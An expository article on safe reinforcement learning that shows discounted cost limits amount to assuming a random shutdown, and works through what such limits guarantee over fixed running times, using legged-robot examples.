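# Discount factors as implicit termination hazards in safe reinforcement learning constraints

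## What does a discounted safety constraint say?

Reinforcement learning trains software to make a series of decisions. The software tries actions, receives a numerical reward for what follows, and gradually comes to favour the actions that lead to more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, called a cost, which measures harm, and limits it. In the most common version, the limit applies to a weighted sum of costs over time. For each step further into the future, a cost's weight is multiplied by the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 written γ (gamma).

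A controller for a legged robot picks a new movement 20 times a second, and its designer has chosen γ = 0.99. Falling over has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0. The designer requires the expected discounted cost to stay at or below 0.01. Suppose the owner switches the robot on and leaves it running for a month, which comes to about 52 million decisions. A fall at the first step adds 1 to the discounted sum, a fall after five seconds adds 0.37, a fall after thirty seconds adds 0.0024, and a fall after a minute adds about six millionths. Even a robot certain to fall once, after thirty seconds, would meet the limit, so the limit does not cap the chance of a fall during the month at one per cent.

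### The model behind the limit

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the system is in some *state*, which for the robot includes its joint angles, its speed and the slope of the floor. The controller picks an *action*, and the system moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Each move brings a *reward*, perhaps for distance walked. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, and training searches for a policy with a high expected total reward, normally with later rewards discounted.

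Nothing prevents a robot trained only to maximize reward from hurting someone if that increases its reward. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a factory robot arm that might damage itself or the plant, or hurt people nearby, while learning to assemble a new product. A designer could penalize such harm in the reward, but would have to choose the size of the penalty. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* when they trained a humanoid robot to squat without letting its base drop below 0.4 metres. A well-chosen penalty worked about as well as an explicit constraint, but the right size varied a great deal between tasks, and they saw no clear way to choose it in advance.

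A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps reward and harm apart. It adds a cost c to each step and a cost limit d, and asks for the policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy

J = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + γ³c₃ + …] ≤ d.

Here c₀ is the cost at the first step, c₁ the cost at the next, and so on. E is the expected value, the average over possible runs given the policy and the distribution of starting states. J is the discounted cost. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own limit. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the definition in its usual current form, with a single γ for both reward and cost, although the two discount factors can mathematically differ.

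The meaning of J depends on how the designer defines the cost. Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, recommend the simplest scheme, a cost of 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, because users then only need to detect violations. In their set-up a violation also ends the run, so each run incurs this cost at most once. They describe the resulting J as "the failure probability discounted over time" and argue that this makes d easier to choose. A designer can think about 0.01 more easily than about a limit in arbitrary units, but J is not the probability of failure within an hour, a month, or any other stated period.

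### Expected cost, probability and certainty

Even without discounting, a limit on J is a limit on an average. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, for its own constraint, an expected cost below d does not guarantee that every run stays below d.

Suppose a drone incurs an undiscounted cost of 1 for every step it spends too close to a wall. Under policy A, 1 per cent of flights stray too close, each for a single step. Under policy B, only 0.01 per cent of flights do, but each stays there for a hundred steps. Both policies have an expected cost of 0.01 per flight, although a violation is a hundred times as likely under A. Neither policy would satisfy someone who wanted no violations at all.

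These are different requirements, and Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set them side by side along with several others:

- **Expected cost.** J ≤ d, as above.
- **Probability of any violation.** The chance that the system is in an unsafe state at one or more steps of a run must not exceed some δ. Control theorists call this a joint chance constraint.
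- **No violation with probability 1.** The cost must stay within its threshold at every step of every run, leaving aside events of probability zero.

Which requirement suits a problem depends on the harm. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a budget for summed costs is natural for quantities such as fuel or total exposure, where the accumulated amount matters. It fits less well when each step has its own operating limit, as with joint torque. For a robot that might crush a hand, most people would want the second or third requirement.

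Safety constraints in reinforcement learning usually limit an expected sum of costs, largely because it has the same mathematical form as an expected sum of rewards, so existing training methods work almost unchanged. Joint chance constraints are much harder to optimise directly. When Mestres and colleagues used one as the training signal, learning tended to stall, possibly because each run gives only a single yes or no, and they went back to a sum of costs.

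A reasonable argument for the substitution is that the probability of at least one violation never exceeds the expected number of violations, so keeping the expected number below δ also keeps the probability below δ. But a probability below δ does not guarantee an expected number below δ, which is why Mestres and colleagues say that the two formulations are not equivalent. Policy B, for example, has violations in only one flight in ten thousand but would still break a limit of 0.001 on the expected number.

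The guarantee also depends heavily on which sum the designer limits. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces the chance constraint with the probability of being safe averaged over the steps of a run, and describes the result as necessary for safety but not sufficient. For example, a robot that leaves the safe region at one step in every hundred, on every run, is safe at 99 per cent of its steps but never completes a fully safe run.

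The expected number of violations is an upper bound on the probability that a run contains at least one violation. With discounting, a violation at step t still makes the whole run unsafe but adds only γ^t to the sum, so the expected discounted sum can be smaller than that probability.

### Why designers discount

*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) collects the justifications for discounting, which reduce to three.

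One interpretation is that earlier outcomes matter more. People often prefer a reward now to the same reward later, and money loses value over time. On this view, γ corresponds to an interest rate of (1 − γ)/γ per step. This is sensible for an annual budget. It seems implausible for the legged robot, where it means interest of about 1 per cent every twentieth of a second and makes a fall now some 170,000 times as bad as a fall a minute from now.

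Another reason to discount is mathematical convenience. A controller that incurs a cost of 1 at every step forever has an infinite total cost, which makes a limit on the total useless. With γ = 0.99, its discounted cost is 100. Discounting also helps algorithms converge. Many methods estimate the long-run value of a state by repeatedly adding the immediate reward to γ times the estimated value of the next state. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that with γ below 1 this update is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two sets of estimates closer together, so repeating it leads to the same answer from any starting guess. In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) keep the sum finite without discounting by assuming that every run ends within some fixed time. They justify this assumption by the time-outs that most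 training uses, and note that discounting future costs could relax it.

The remaining reason to discount is that the process may end, for example because someone shuts the robot down or its engine fails. If the chance of ending is 1 − γ after every step, whatever the agent does, then the discounted sum equals the expected undiscounted sum up to the moment of stopping, and 1 − γ is the termination hazard. Dewanto and Gallagher caution that a constant γ describes random endings badly when the chance of ending depends on the agent's state or actions.

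They also separate inherent discounting, where γ records a fact about the environment, from artificial discounting, where γ is part of the solution method. For robots, discounting is nearly always artificial. Practitioners don't choose γ = 0.99 because they measured one shutdown per hundred control steps. Mestres and colleagues prove that a suitable limit on summed cost implies their probability constraint exactly when γ = 1, but they report training with γ below 1 because it worked better in practice.

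Discounting by γ gives the same weights as assuming a process that may end, even if the designer chose γ only for convenience. In two papers on learned safety, a discount that helps with convergence also has this meaning. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents a method for reaching a target while avoiding danger. Its update rule was not guaranteed to be a contraction without discounting, so the paper adds a γ, which it interprets as the probability that the episode continues. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) starts from perpetual safety and substitutes a discounted quantity with better convergence properties. That quantity is the probability of staying safe until a random stopping time rather than forever.

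In *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) call discounting a "mathematical hack". They allow that it may suit financial markets but consider it dangerous in robotics. Their example is a corridor of six squares, numbered 0 to 5, with the robot on square 0 and the goal on square 5. Each move costs one more than the number of the square it starts from, so walking to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, after which there is no further cost. The robot can instead push against the wall at square 0 forever, at a cost of 1 per step. Without discounting, walking is better because pushing forever has infinite total cost. With a discount factor of 0.9, pushing costs 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and walking costs about 11.4, so under the optimal policy the robot never leaves square 0.

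That decision would be reasonable for a robot that will be switched off after about ten steps, but it makes no sense for one with no time limit. Raising γ to 0.99 fixes this case because the wall's cost then rises to 100. Georgiev and colleagues still regard such tuning as a heuristic, and a longer or steeper corridor would bring the problem back. Their robot minimises cost and has no safety limit, but the sum it minimises has the same form as the J that a CMDP keeps below d.

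### Five seconds and a month

The *effective horizon* is 1/(1 − γ), the mean number of steps counted before the random stop. For γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, or five seconds at 20 steps a second. Later steps still carry weight. About 63 per cent of the total weight falls in the first five seconds, and 99 per cent in the first 23.

The horizon in seconds depends on the control rate as well as on γ. Mestres and colleagues trained humanoid policies that act 50 times a second and a drone policy that acts 100 times a second. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon would be two seconds for the humanoid and one for the drone. An engineer who doubles the control rate but keeps γ the same halves the period that the safety limit mostly covers, perhaps without noticing.

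The termination hazard is easy to confuse with the *failure hazard*, h, which is the probability that a system still safe fails at the next step. *EigenSafe* (2025), a framework for assessing robot safety, treats the first exit from the safe set, at the first violation time τ, as a permanent failure, so the probability of still being safe never rises over time. If h is one in a million at every step, the legged robot will walk for about 14 hours on average before it falls. The failure hazard depends on the robot's motors, its policy and the floor, and may rise as the joints wear. The termination hazard is a setting in a configuration file, so for a policy that is already trained, changing γ from 0.99 to 0.999 does not change the robot's chance of falling.

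How much the difference matters depends on how people use the system. Mestres and colleagues trained in ten-second episodes (500 decisions for the humanoid and 1,000 for the drone) and reset the simulator after each one. A machine that returns to the same dock in the same condition every few minutes also operates in short episodes, even if its owner keeps it for years. *Indefinite deployment* is use with no planned end and no regular return to the starting conditions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists two standard models for such tasks, one based on discounting and the other on the long-run average per step. Safe reinforcement learning mostly uses discounting.

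The legged robot left on for a month is close to this case. It runs for N = 51.84 million steps, or 518,400 effective horizons, and no one resets it to its starting state during that time.

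## Why is discounting the same as stopping at a random time?

A fall after thirty seconds, at step 600, adds 0.99^600 ≈ 0.0024 to the legged robot's discounted cost. A second robot runs the same policy, but its owner switches it off with probability 0.01 after every step, regardless of what it is doing. The chance that it is still running at step 600 is also 0.99^600. If either robot, when still running, is certain to fall at that step and at no other, the first has a discounted cost of about 0.0024, and the second has a probability of about 0.0024 of falling before it is switched off. The same agreement holds for any policy and any pattern of harm, and the proof is short.

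### The proof

Let T be the last step that counts. The run stops after each step with probability 1 − γ, so T equals t if the run continues t times and then stops:

P(T = t) = (1 − γ)γ^t, for t = 0, 1, 2, …

For step t to count at all, the run only has to continue t times:

P(T ≥ t) = γ^t.

The stopped robot's total cost is the plain sum c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T, without weights. Write 1(t ≤ T) for a number that is 1 if step t counts and 0 if it doesn't, and let Σ run over all steps from 0 onwards. Then:

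1. E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] = E[Σ 1(t ≤ T) c_t]
2. = Σ E[1(t ≤ T) c_t]
3. = Σ P(T ≥ t) E[c_t]
4. = Σ γ^t E[c_t]
5. = E[Σ γ^t c_t] = J.

Line 1 only rewrites the sum. Line 2 exchanges the sum and the expectation, and line 5 exchanges them back. This is always valid if the costs are nonnegative. If some are negative, it is still valid as long as every cost is at most some constant M in absolute value, because both sides are then at most M/(1 − γ) in absolute value. Line 3 requires T to be independent of c_t, so that the expected value of the product equals the product of the expected values.

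*Markov Decision Processes on Borel Spaces with Total Cost and Random Horizon* (Cruz-Suárez, Ilhuicatzi-Roldán and Montes-de-Oca, 2013) reaches the result in a way that may be easier to picture, by first fixing the length of the run. A run with T = n includes the costs of steps 0 to n, and its total enters the average with weight P(T = n). The cost at step t therefore appears in the total for every n ≥ t, and its weights add up to P(T ≥ t). This argument works for any random horizon that is independent of the run. The geometric distribution used here gives the powers of γ, and a different distribution of T gives different weights.

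The independence assumption matters because the expected cost can change when T depends on the robot's condition, even if T's distribution stays the same. Take γ = 0.5, and suppose that half of all robots have a defect that incurs a cost of 1 at every step, while the others incur none. The expected discounted cost is half of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which is 1. The expected total cost is also 1 if the owner tosses a fair coin after every step to decide whether to switch a robot off, regardless of its condition. Now suppose she switches off all the defective robots after step 0 and starts tossing coins for the sound ones after step 1. T has the same distribution as before, since half of the robots still stop at step 0, but the expected total cost is 0.5. If she switches off the sound robots first and tosses coins for the defective ones, it is 1.5.

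So the identity does not cover an operator who stops a robot because it is about to hit someone. When the chance of stopping varies with the state, the weights must vary with the state too. The identity also does not cover a policy that knows in advance when the stop will come and acts accordingly.

### The total cost and the last cost

A second identity looks much like the first. Count only the cost at the single step T and ignore everything before it. The weight of step t is then the probability that T equals t, so

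E[c_T] = Σ (1 − γ)γ^t E[c_t] = (1 − γ)J.

In *Blackwell-Optimal Strategies in Priority Mean-Payoff Games*, Gimbert and Zielonka (2010) explain discounted games as games in which one player pays the other once, when the game stops, and the last state determines the amount. Game theorists often include the factor 1 − γ in the definition of the payoff, as Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019) do in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*. This keeps the payoff on the scale of a single step, so a cost of 1 at every step gives (1 − γ)J = 1.

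Both forms are correct, but it is easy to equate the left side of one with the right side of the other. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* does this in a remark on the equivalence. It treats γ^t(1 − γ), the probability that step t is the last, as the probability that step t counts toward the total, and so equates the expected running total with (1 − γ)J. If the reward is 1 at every step and γ = 0.99, the expected running total is the expected number of steps, which is 100, but the formula gives 1.

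The extra factor matters little in that paper, because multiplying every policy's score by the same positive constant does not change which policy is best, and the paper's safety constraint correctly divides its threshold by 1 − γ. The factor matters more when a cost is compared with a fixed limit. Suppose a designer intends J ≤ 0.01 with γ = 0.99, but the software computes (1 − γ)J. A robot that is certain to fall at the first step has J = 1 and (1 − γ)J = 0.01, so it meets the limit.

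The numbering of steps can also cause smaller problems. Puterman and Chan (2022), in *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, start at step 1, so their T is the number of steps counted and is one larger than the T used here, but the discounted sum is the same. However, a model that tosses the coin before the first step, instead of after it, multiplies every weight by γ and gives γJ, which is an error of 1 per cent for γ = 0.99.

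### An added "off" state

We can also build the random stop into the decision process itself by adding one new state, "off". For every ordinary state and every action, we multiply all the old transition probabilities by γ and assign the remaining 1 − γ to a move to "off". This new state is *absorbing*, meaning that the system never leaves once it enters, and staying there incurs no cost. Iida and Mori (1996), in *Markov Decision Processes with Random Horizon*, use an absorbing state to mark the end of a project.

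Suppose an action keeps the legged robot balanced with probability 0.9 and makes it stumble with probability 0.1. Multiplying by γ = 0.99 changes these probabilities to 0.891 and 0.099, and the robot goes to "off" with the remaining probability of 0.01. Each move among the ordinary states contributes one factor of γ, so any sequence of t such moves has γ^t times its original probability. The expected cost at step t is therefore also multiplied by γ^t, and the expected undiscounted total equals J.

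The construction also explains why training methods cannot tell the two models apart. Cesa-Bianchi (2025), in *Discounted MDP*, a set of lecture notes, proves the standard equation for the value of a fixed policy. Written for costs, with P(s′|s) as the policy's chance of moving from s to s′, it is

V(s) = c(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) V(s′).

V(s) is the expected discounted cost of a run that starts in state s. In the model with the "off" state, the transition probabilities include the factor γ, and "off" adds (1 − γ) × 0 to the equation for V(s). That term is zero, so the equation is the same in both models, and an algorithm that solves it performs the same arithmetic.

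Gimbert and Zielonka have a variant for the form that counts only the last reward before the stop. They give each ordinary state its own absorbing copy, which repeats that state's reward for ever. The long-run average reward of the whole run therefore equals the reward of the last ordinary state, and its expected value is the discounted sum of rewards multiplied by 1 − γ.

### A lifetime that never gets shorter

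A person who has lived 90 years has fewer years left, on average, than a newborn. The random stop does not behave like that. If the run has reached step t, the chance that it goes on for at least k more steps is

P(T ≥ t + k | T ≥ t) = γ^(t+k)/γ^t = γ^k,

and t has dropped out. This property is called memorylessness. For the legged robot, the expected number of steps still to come is 100 at switch-on and 100 an hour later. The probability that a robot with this termination hazard runs for a whole month is about 1 in 10^226,000. If one did, its expected remaining life would still be five seconds.

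Memorylessness greatly simplifies the mathematics because the future from a given state looks the same at every step, so a policy gains nothing by depending on the time. Puterman and Chan therefore restrict the search in infinite-horizon models to stationary policies, which apply the same rule at every step. If the end is fixed or the chance of ending changes over time, the best action may depend on the remaining lifetime. Iida and Mori construct a two-state example in which the chance of ending changes once, after the first stage, and no stationary policy is optimal, even one that chooses its actions at random.

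They also computed how many units a shop should order at first if its product may be discontinued at a random date. With a mean lifetime of three periods, the best first order fell from 8 units to 5 as the spread of possible lifetimes grew. The best order therefore depended on more than the mean, which is a reason for caution about the effective horizon. Two systems that both run for 100 steps on average may need different policies if one always stops at step 100 and the other has a constant chance of stopping at each step.

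Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe discounting using survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last. They work in continuous time, where a lifetime is memoryless only if its hazard is constant. They also consider a hazard that is constant but unknown. Long survival is evidence that the hazard is low, so the expected hazard falls over time, and the discount weights follow a hyperbola instead of an exponential curve.

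In one version of the formula, the expected hazard after t seconds is 2/(10 + t) per second. It starts at 0.2 per second, the same as the legged robot's termination hazard (20 steps per second at 0.01 each). After a month without a stop, it has fallen to about one in 1.3 million per second. A constant γ doesn't allow for this kind of learning, so the weights for the next minute are the same after a month of running as at the start.

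### Restarting instead of stopping

The restart interpretation replaces the "off" state with a restart. After every step, the robot returns with probability 1 − γ to a starting state drawn from the same distribution as before. Otherwise it carries on. The process never ends and consists of independent cycles, each distributed like the stopped run. A cycle has expected cost J and lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, so the long-run average cost per step is J divided by 1/(1 − γ), or (1 − γ)J.

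Cesa-Bianchi's notes contain the same fact in another form. They define an *occupancy measure* q(s, a), the discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. Its entries add up to 1/(1 − γ), and it satisfies a flow equation. With μ for the starting distribution and q(s′) for the sum of q(s′, a) over all actions, the equation for each state s′ is

q(s′) = μ(s′) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) q(s, a),

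where the sum covers all states s and actions a. Multiply both sides by 1 − γ and write ν for (1 − γ)q:

ν(s′) = (1 − γ)μ(s′) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) ν(s, a).

The entries of ν add up to 1, so ν is a probability distribution. The right-hand side is the distribution after one step if the system starts from ν and then either restarts, with probability 1 − γ, or makes an ordinary move. Since the right-hand side equals ν, the step leaves the distribution unchanged, so ν gives the long-run share of time that the system with restarts spends in each state.

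Under this reading, the limit applies to the restarted robot's average cost per step. With γ = 0.99 and d = 0.01, that average can be at most 0.0001. Over the 51.84 million steps of a month, the robot would restart about 518,400 times and, if it were exactly at the limit, fall about 5,184 times. This reading fits a simulator that keeps returning the robot to its starting position better than it fits a robot in someone's house.

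The restarted system's average can be very far from its average without restarts. Suppose a motor overheats after one minute of continuous running and stays too hot, at a cost of 1 per step from step 1,200 onwards. Then J is 0.99^1200/0.01 ≈ 0.0006, well inside the limit of 0.01. The restarted robot has a hot motor for only about six steps in a million, because someone nearly always resets it before the minute is up. Without resets, the motor would be too hot for the whole month except the first minute.

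### Equal averages, different distributions

The identity equates only the expected values of the two sums, which can differ on individual runs. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a system always incurs a cost of 1 at step 0 and another at step 2. Its discounted sum is 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 on every run. The stopped sum is 2 if the run reaches step 2 (probability 0.81) and 1 if it stops earlier (probability 0.19), so its average is also 1.81.

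Now suppose the designer requires that the total exceed 1.9 with probability at most 0.05. The discounted sum meets this requirement because it never exceeds 1.9, but the stopped sum exceeds 1.9 in 81 per cent of runs. The two sums can also differ in whether they meet a limit on the variance or on the average of the worst 5 per cent of outcomes. A designer who wants to control rare, bad runs therefore needs to specify which sum the requirement applies to, since meeting it for one does not guarantee meeting it for the other.

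Puterman and Chan make a related point about money. A *risk-neutral* person, who cares only about expected value, is indifferent between a certain $100 and an even chance of $200 or nothing. Most people aren't risk-neutral about money or injuries. For them, the stopped robot and the discounted robot pose different problems, even though J is the same.

Two special cases do survive the translation. One is a cost of 1 at the first violation and 0 at all other times, as in Berducci and Grosu's scheme. The stopped sum is then 1 if the violation comes no later than T and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is a probability:

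J = P(τ ≤ T).

The "failure probability discounted over time" is therefore exactly the chance that the first violation happens no later than the random stop. If violations can happen repeatedly, the chance of at least one before the stop is at most J, because the probability of at least one violation can't exceed the expected number of violations.

The other case is a limit of d = 0. Every step has a positive chance of counting, so if costs are never negative, J can be zero only if the chance of any cost at any step is zero. This is the only limit for which the choice of γ doesn't change which policies satisfy the constraint. In practice, numerical error can break this equivalence, because a computer typically rounds a weight of 10^-1000 to zero.

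### From Shapley's games to safety limits

The stopping version came first. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, introduced games in which two players move through a set of positions, choosing actions at the same time, and one pays the other after each round. Hansen, Koucký and colleagues (2018), in *Exact Algorithms for Solving Stochastic Games*, describe how Shapley kept the total payment finite by giving the game a positive chance of ending at every position, whichever actions the players chose. Shapley noted that the game could instead run forever with discounted payments.

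Gimbert and Zielonka credit Shapley with the version in which the only payment comes when the game stops. Hansen and colleagues describe payments that add up until the stop, which matches Shapley's proof. *Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) works through that proof. If s is the smallest chance of stopping at any step and M is the largest payment, the expected total is at most M + (1 − s)M + (1 − s)²M + … = M/s. A single payment would not need this bound, because it could never exceed M. The chance of stopping also makes the value update a contraction with factor 1 − s. In modern proofs, γ is the contraction factor.

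Game theorists treated endless play as a different problem. In *Stochastic games with zero stop probabilities*, a 1957 paper, Gillette judged players by their long-run average payment. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* later gave an algorithm for games that never end. Hansen and colleagues recount that for years no one knew whether one such game, with only three positions, had a well-defined value. Players in these games may also need to remember the past, which Shapley's players never need to do.

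The equivalence then appeared in textbooks on decision processes with a single decision-maker. Cruz-Suárez and colleagues took it from section 5.3 of Martin Puterman's *Markov Decision Processes* (1994), which proves that a discounted problem is equivalent to one with a random horizon that is geometrically distributed and independent of the process. In 1996, Iida and Mori described the result as already known and cited an earlier textbook by Ross. Puterman and Chan still call it "rather surprising" and leave the proof as an exercise.

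Most examples in this literature are things that do end without warning. Puterman and Chan suggest a foraging animal that a predator may kill at any moment. Cruz-Suárez and colleagues mention bankruptcies, equipment failures and the extinction of a natural resource. For these, 1 − γ could estimate the real probability of ending at each step. But Puterman and Chan consider discounting inappropriate for long-running systems with frequent decisions, such as a queue that a controller inspects every second, because the controller cares about long-term performance and a later second is worth no less than an earlier one. The legged robot seems much closer to the queue than to the animal.

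A system can have both a real chance of ending and an artificial discount. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Discount Factors and Random Horizon* (Ilhuicatzi-Roldán, Cruz-Suárez and Chávez-Rodríguez, 2017) shows that the discount factor and the probability of continuing multiply. If the legged robot has a one-in-50-million chance of actually shutting down at each step, and its designer sets γ to 0.99, the combined factor is 0.99 × 0.99999998, or 0.98999998. The robot's real lifetime, more than three weeks on average, has practically no effect on the weights.

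The random stop behind a discounted safety limit is a mathematical device. A programmer could implement it in training by stopping each simulated run with probability 0.01 after every step and averaging the runs' total unweighted costs. This would estimate J correctly, and half of the runs would last 69 steps or fewer, about three and a half seconds. But the finished policy has no random stop, so in the owner's house the robot will reach step 600 unless a fault or a person intervenes.

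## What does a discounted limit guarantee over a given running time?

The legged robot's owner wants to know the chance of a violation within a fixed running time of N steps, such as an hour, rather than before a random stop. A limit on J caps that chance only for short running times. With γ = 0.99 and d = 0.01, it gives no cap beyond 23 seconds.

### A constant chance of failure

The easiest case is a failure hazard that never changes. At every step, a legged robot that is still standing falls with probability h, and the fall ends the run. To fall first at step t, it has to survive steps 0 to t − 1 and then fall, which has probability h(1 − h)^t. A fall at step t adds γ^t to the discounted cost, so

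J = Σ γ^t h(1 − h)^t = h/(1 − γ(1 − h)) = h/(1 − γ + γh).

This is again the probability that the robot falls no later than the random stop. At each step, the robot falls with probability h, or survives and then stops with probability (1 − h)(1 − γ). The denominator is the sum of these two probabilities.

With γ = 0.99 and h = 0.0001, J is 0.0001/0.010099, or about 0.0099, which meets a limit of 0.01. But the robot falls after about eight minutes on average. Its chance of falling is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5 per cent, within 1,000 steps (50 seconds) and 99.995 per cent within 100,000 steps (83 minutes).

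The limit still bounds the chance of failure for such a robot if its hazard is known to be constant. When h is small, J is close to h/(1 − γ), which here is 100h, and that is also roughly the chance of a fall within 100 steps. Setting d = 0.01 therefore caps the chance of failure at about 1 per cent per effective horizon, or per five seconds. The limit also gives a bound for any other running time, because J ≤ 0.01 forces h to be at most 0.000101, and a constant h determines the chance of failure over any period.

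J is not evidence that the hazard is constant, though. If a joint comes loose after one minute and the hazard jumps from 0.0001 to 0.01, J rises by less than six millionths, so the robot still meets the limit. But if the robot is standing when the joint comes loose, it has a 99.999 per cent chance of falling during the next minute.

A system with any constant hazard h above zero eventually fails, because its chance of surviving N steps, (1 − h)^N, shrinks towards zero as N grows. *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about systems with unbounded random disturbances. No controller can keep their probability of safety at a given level forever, so the paper requires safety only over a fixed number of future steps. Discounting should therefore be judged on how long a period it covers rather than on whether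 it guarantees safety for all time.

### A bound for any system

Now drop the assumption about the hazard. Let every step in violation cost 1, and let τ be the first violation time. We can bound the chance of a violation by step N as follows:

1. Ignore everything after step N. Costs are never negative, so J is at least the sum of γ^t P(violation at t) over steps 0 to N.
2. Replace each weight in that sum with the smallest one, γ^N. The sum can only fall, so J is at least γ^N times the expected number of violations up to step N.
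3. The expected number of violations is at least the probability of one or more, so J ≥ γ^N P(τ ≤ N).

If J ≤ d, it follows that

P(τ ≤ N) ≤ d/γ^N.

*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* proves a more general version for any weights that never increase over time. The random stop T gives a quicker proof of the version here. If the violation occurs by step N and the stop comes at step N or later, the violation occurs no later than the stop. The two events are independent, so their joint probability is γ^N P(τ ≤ N), which cannot exceed J.

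For d = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 2.7 per cent at step 100, 7.5 per cent at step 200, 20 per cent at step 300, 56 per cent at step 400 and 99.8 per cent at step 458. From step 459 onwards it exceeds 100 per cent, so it no longer restricts the probability.

This bound cannot be tightened without further assumptions. For any N up to 458, a system could have one violation, at step N, with probability d/γ^N, and otherwise none. Its J would be exactly d, and its chance of a violation by step N would be exactly d/γ^N. At step 459 the violation can be certain, because 0.99^459 is about 0.00992, which is below the limit of 0.01. A robot that falls on every run, 23 seconds after it is switched on, therefore meets the limit. It has the same J as a robot that falls immediately in 0.992 per cent of runs and never falls in the others.

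Wachi and colleagues rewrite discounted limits in a way that makes this result less surprising. They track the remaining budget. At each step, they subtract the step's cost and then divide what is left by γ. Without violations, the budget therefore grows by about 1 per cent per step. It starts at 0.01 and passes 1 at step 459, when it is large enough to allow a violation.

By step 917 the budget has passed 100, which is enough to allow a violation at every step from then on. Counting lasting harm at every step it continues therefore helps only a little. A robot that falls after 46 seconds and never gets up still meets the limit, even with a cost of 1 for every step it spends on the floor.

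A higher γ lengthens the period covered, roughly in proportion to the effective horizon. The table keeps d = 0.01 and 20 steps per second, and counts only the first violation.

| γ | Largest constant hazard within the limit | Chance of failure in 100,000 steps at that hazard | Earliest step at which certain failure meets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.996% | 459 (23 seconds) |
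| 0.999 | 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ | 64% | 4,603 (3 minutes 50 seconds) |
| 0.9999 | 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.6% | 46,050 (38 minutes) |

Even with γ = 0.9999, the limit covers only 38 minutes, less than 1/1,100 of a month. Lowering d helps much less than raising γ. With γ = 0.99, making the limit ten times as strict, at 0.001, extends the period covered only from 23 seconds to 34.

The robot that always falls at step 459 satisfies the discounted limit because the limit applies only to runs that begin at switch-on. A stricter version in Shen and colleagues' theory requires the limit to hold from every safe state. The robot fails this version because its expected discounted cost one step before the fall is 0.99.

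Under the stricter version, the bound applies anew from every safe state. The chance of a violation in any 100 steps is then at most 2.7 per cent, so the chance within 1,000 steps is at most about 24 per cent. The ordinary limit gives no bound over 1,000 steps. Over 100,000 steps, the stricter bound is again practically 100 per cent. Shen and colleagues' practical algorithm goes back to averaging over starting states, because existing training tools do so.

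### What a longer guarantee costs

A designer can also start with a running time N and an acceptable failure probability δ, and require J ≤ δγ^N, which is enough to ensure P(τ ≤ N) ≤ δ. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* states this result as Theorem 2, but counts safe steps instead of unsafe ones. The theorem requires the discounted sum of the safety probabilities to be at least (1 − δ + ε)/(1 − γ), with a slack of ε = δ(1 − γ^N(1 − γ)). The discount weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the discounted sum of the probabilities of being unsafe can be at most δγ^N.

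For N = 1,000, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, that budget is about 4.3 × 10⁻⁷. In the same paper's theorem for fixed-length runs, which weights every step equally, the corresponding budget is 0.01, so discounting alone makes the budget about 23,000 times smaller.

A budget this small rules out many policies that are safe enough. A robot with a constant hazard of 10⁻⁵ has a 1 per cent chance of falling within 1,000 steps, which meets the requirement. But to meet the discounted limit, its hazard would have to be below about 4.3 × 10⁻⁹, which would reduce its chance of falling to about four in a million. The limit has to be this strict because it must also work for a system whose failures all come at step 1,000, where they have the least weight.

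The theorem also has to assume that some policy can meet the limit, and it does this by assuming that some policy stays safe for all time with probability at least 1 − γ^N(1 − γ)δ. In this example, that policy's chance of ever failing could be at most 4.3 in a billion, which no robot with a constant hazard above zero can achieve. This assumption is stronger than necessary, since a robot with a hazard of 4 × 10⁻⁹ violates it but still meets the discounted limit.

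The paper contrasts the discounted theorem with the fixed-length one, and describes the discounted guarantee as covering "an arbitrarily long window", provided that "arbitrarily safe policies" exist. It does not claim safety for all time. The designer must choose the window's length, N, in advance, and the budget shrinks by a factor of γ for every step added.

In the paper's experiment, a simulated agent crossed a square with five obstacles. The discount factor was 0.95, and the required probability of safety was 0.999 for each obstacle. The trained policy was safer than required, based on 500 test evaluations at each checkpoint. This is good evidence about runs like those in the test, but the theorem adds little for longer ones. Without the slack, the constraint allows a discounted sum of 0.001/0.05 = 0.02, and the bound guarantees nothing after step 76. To guarantee the same safety up to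 step 100, the sum would have to be at most 5.9 × 10⁻⁶.

### A probability limit on the discounted sum

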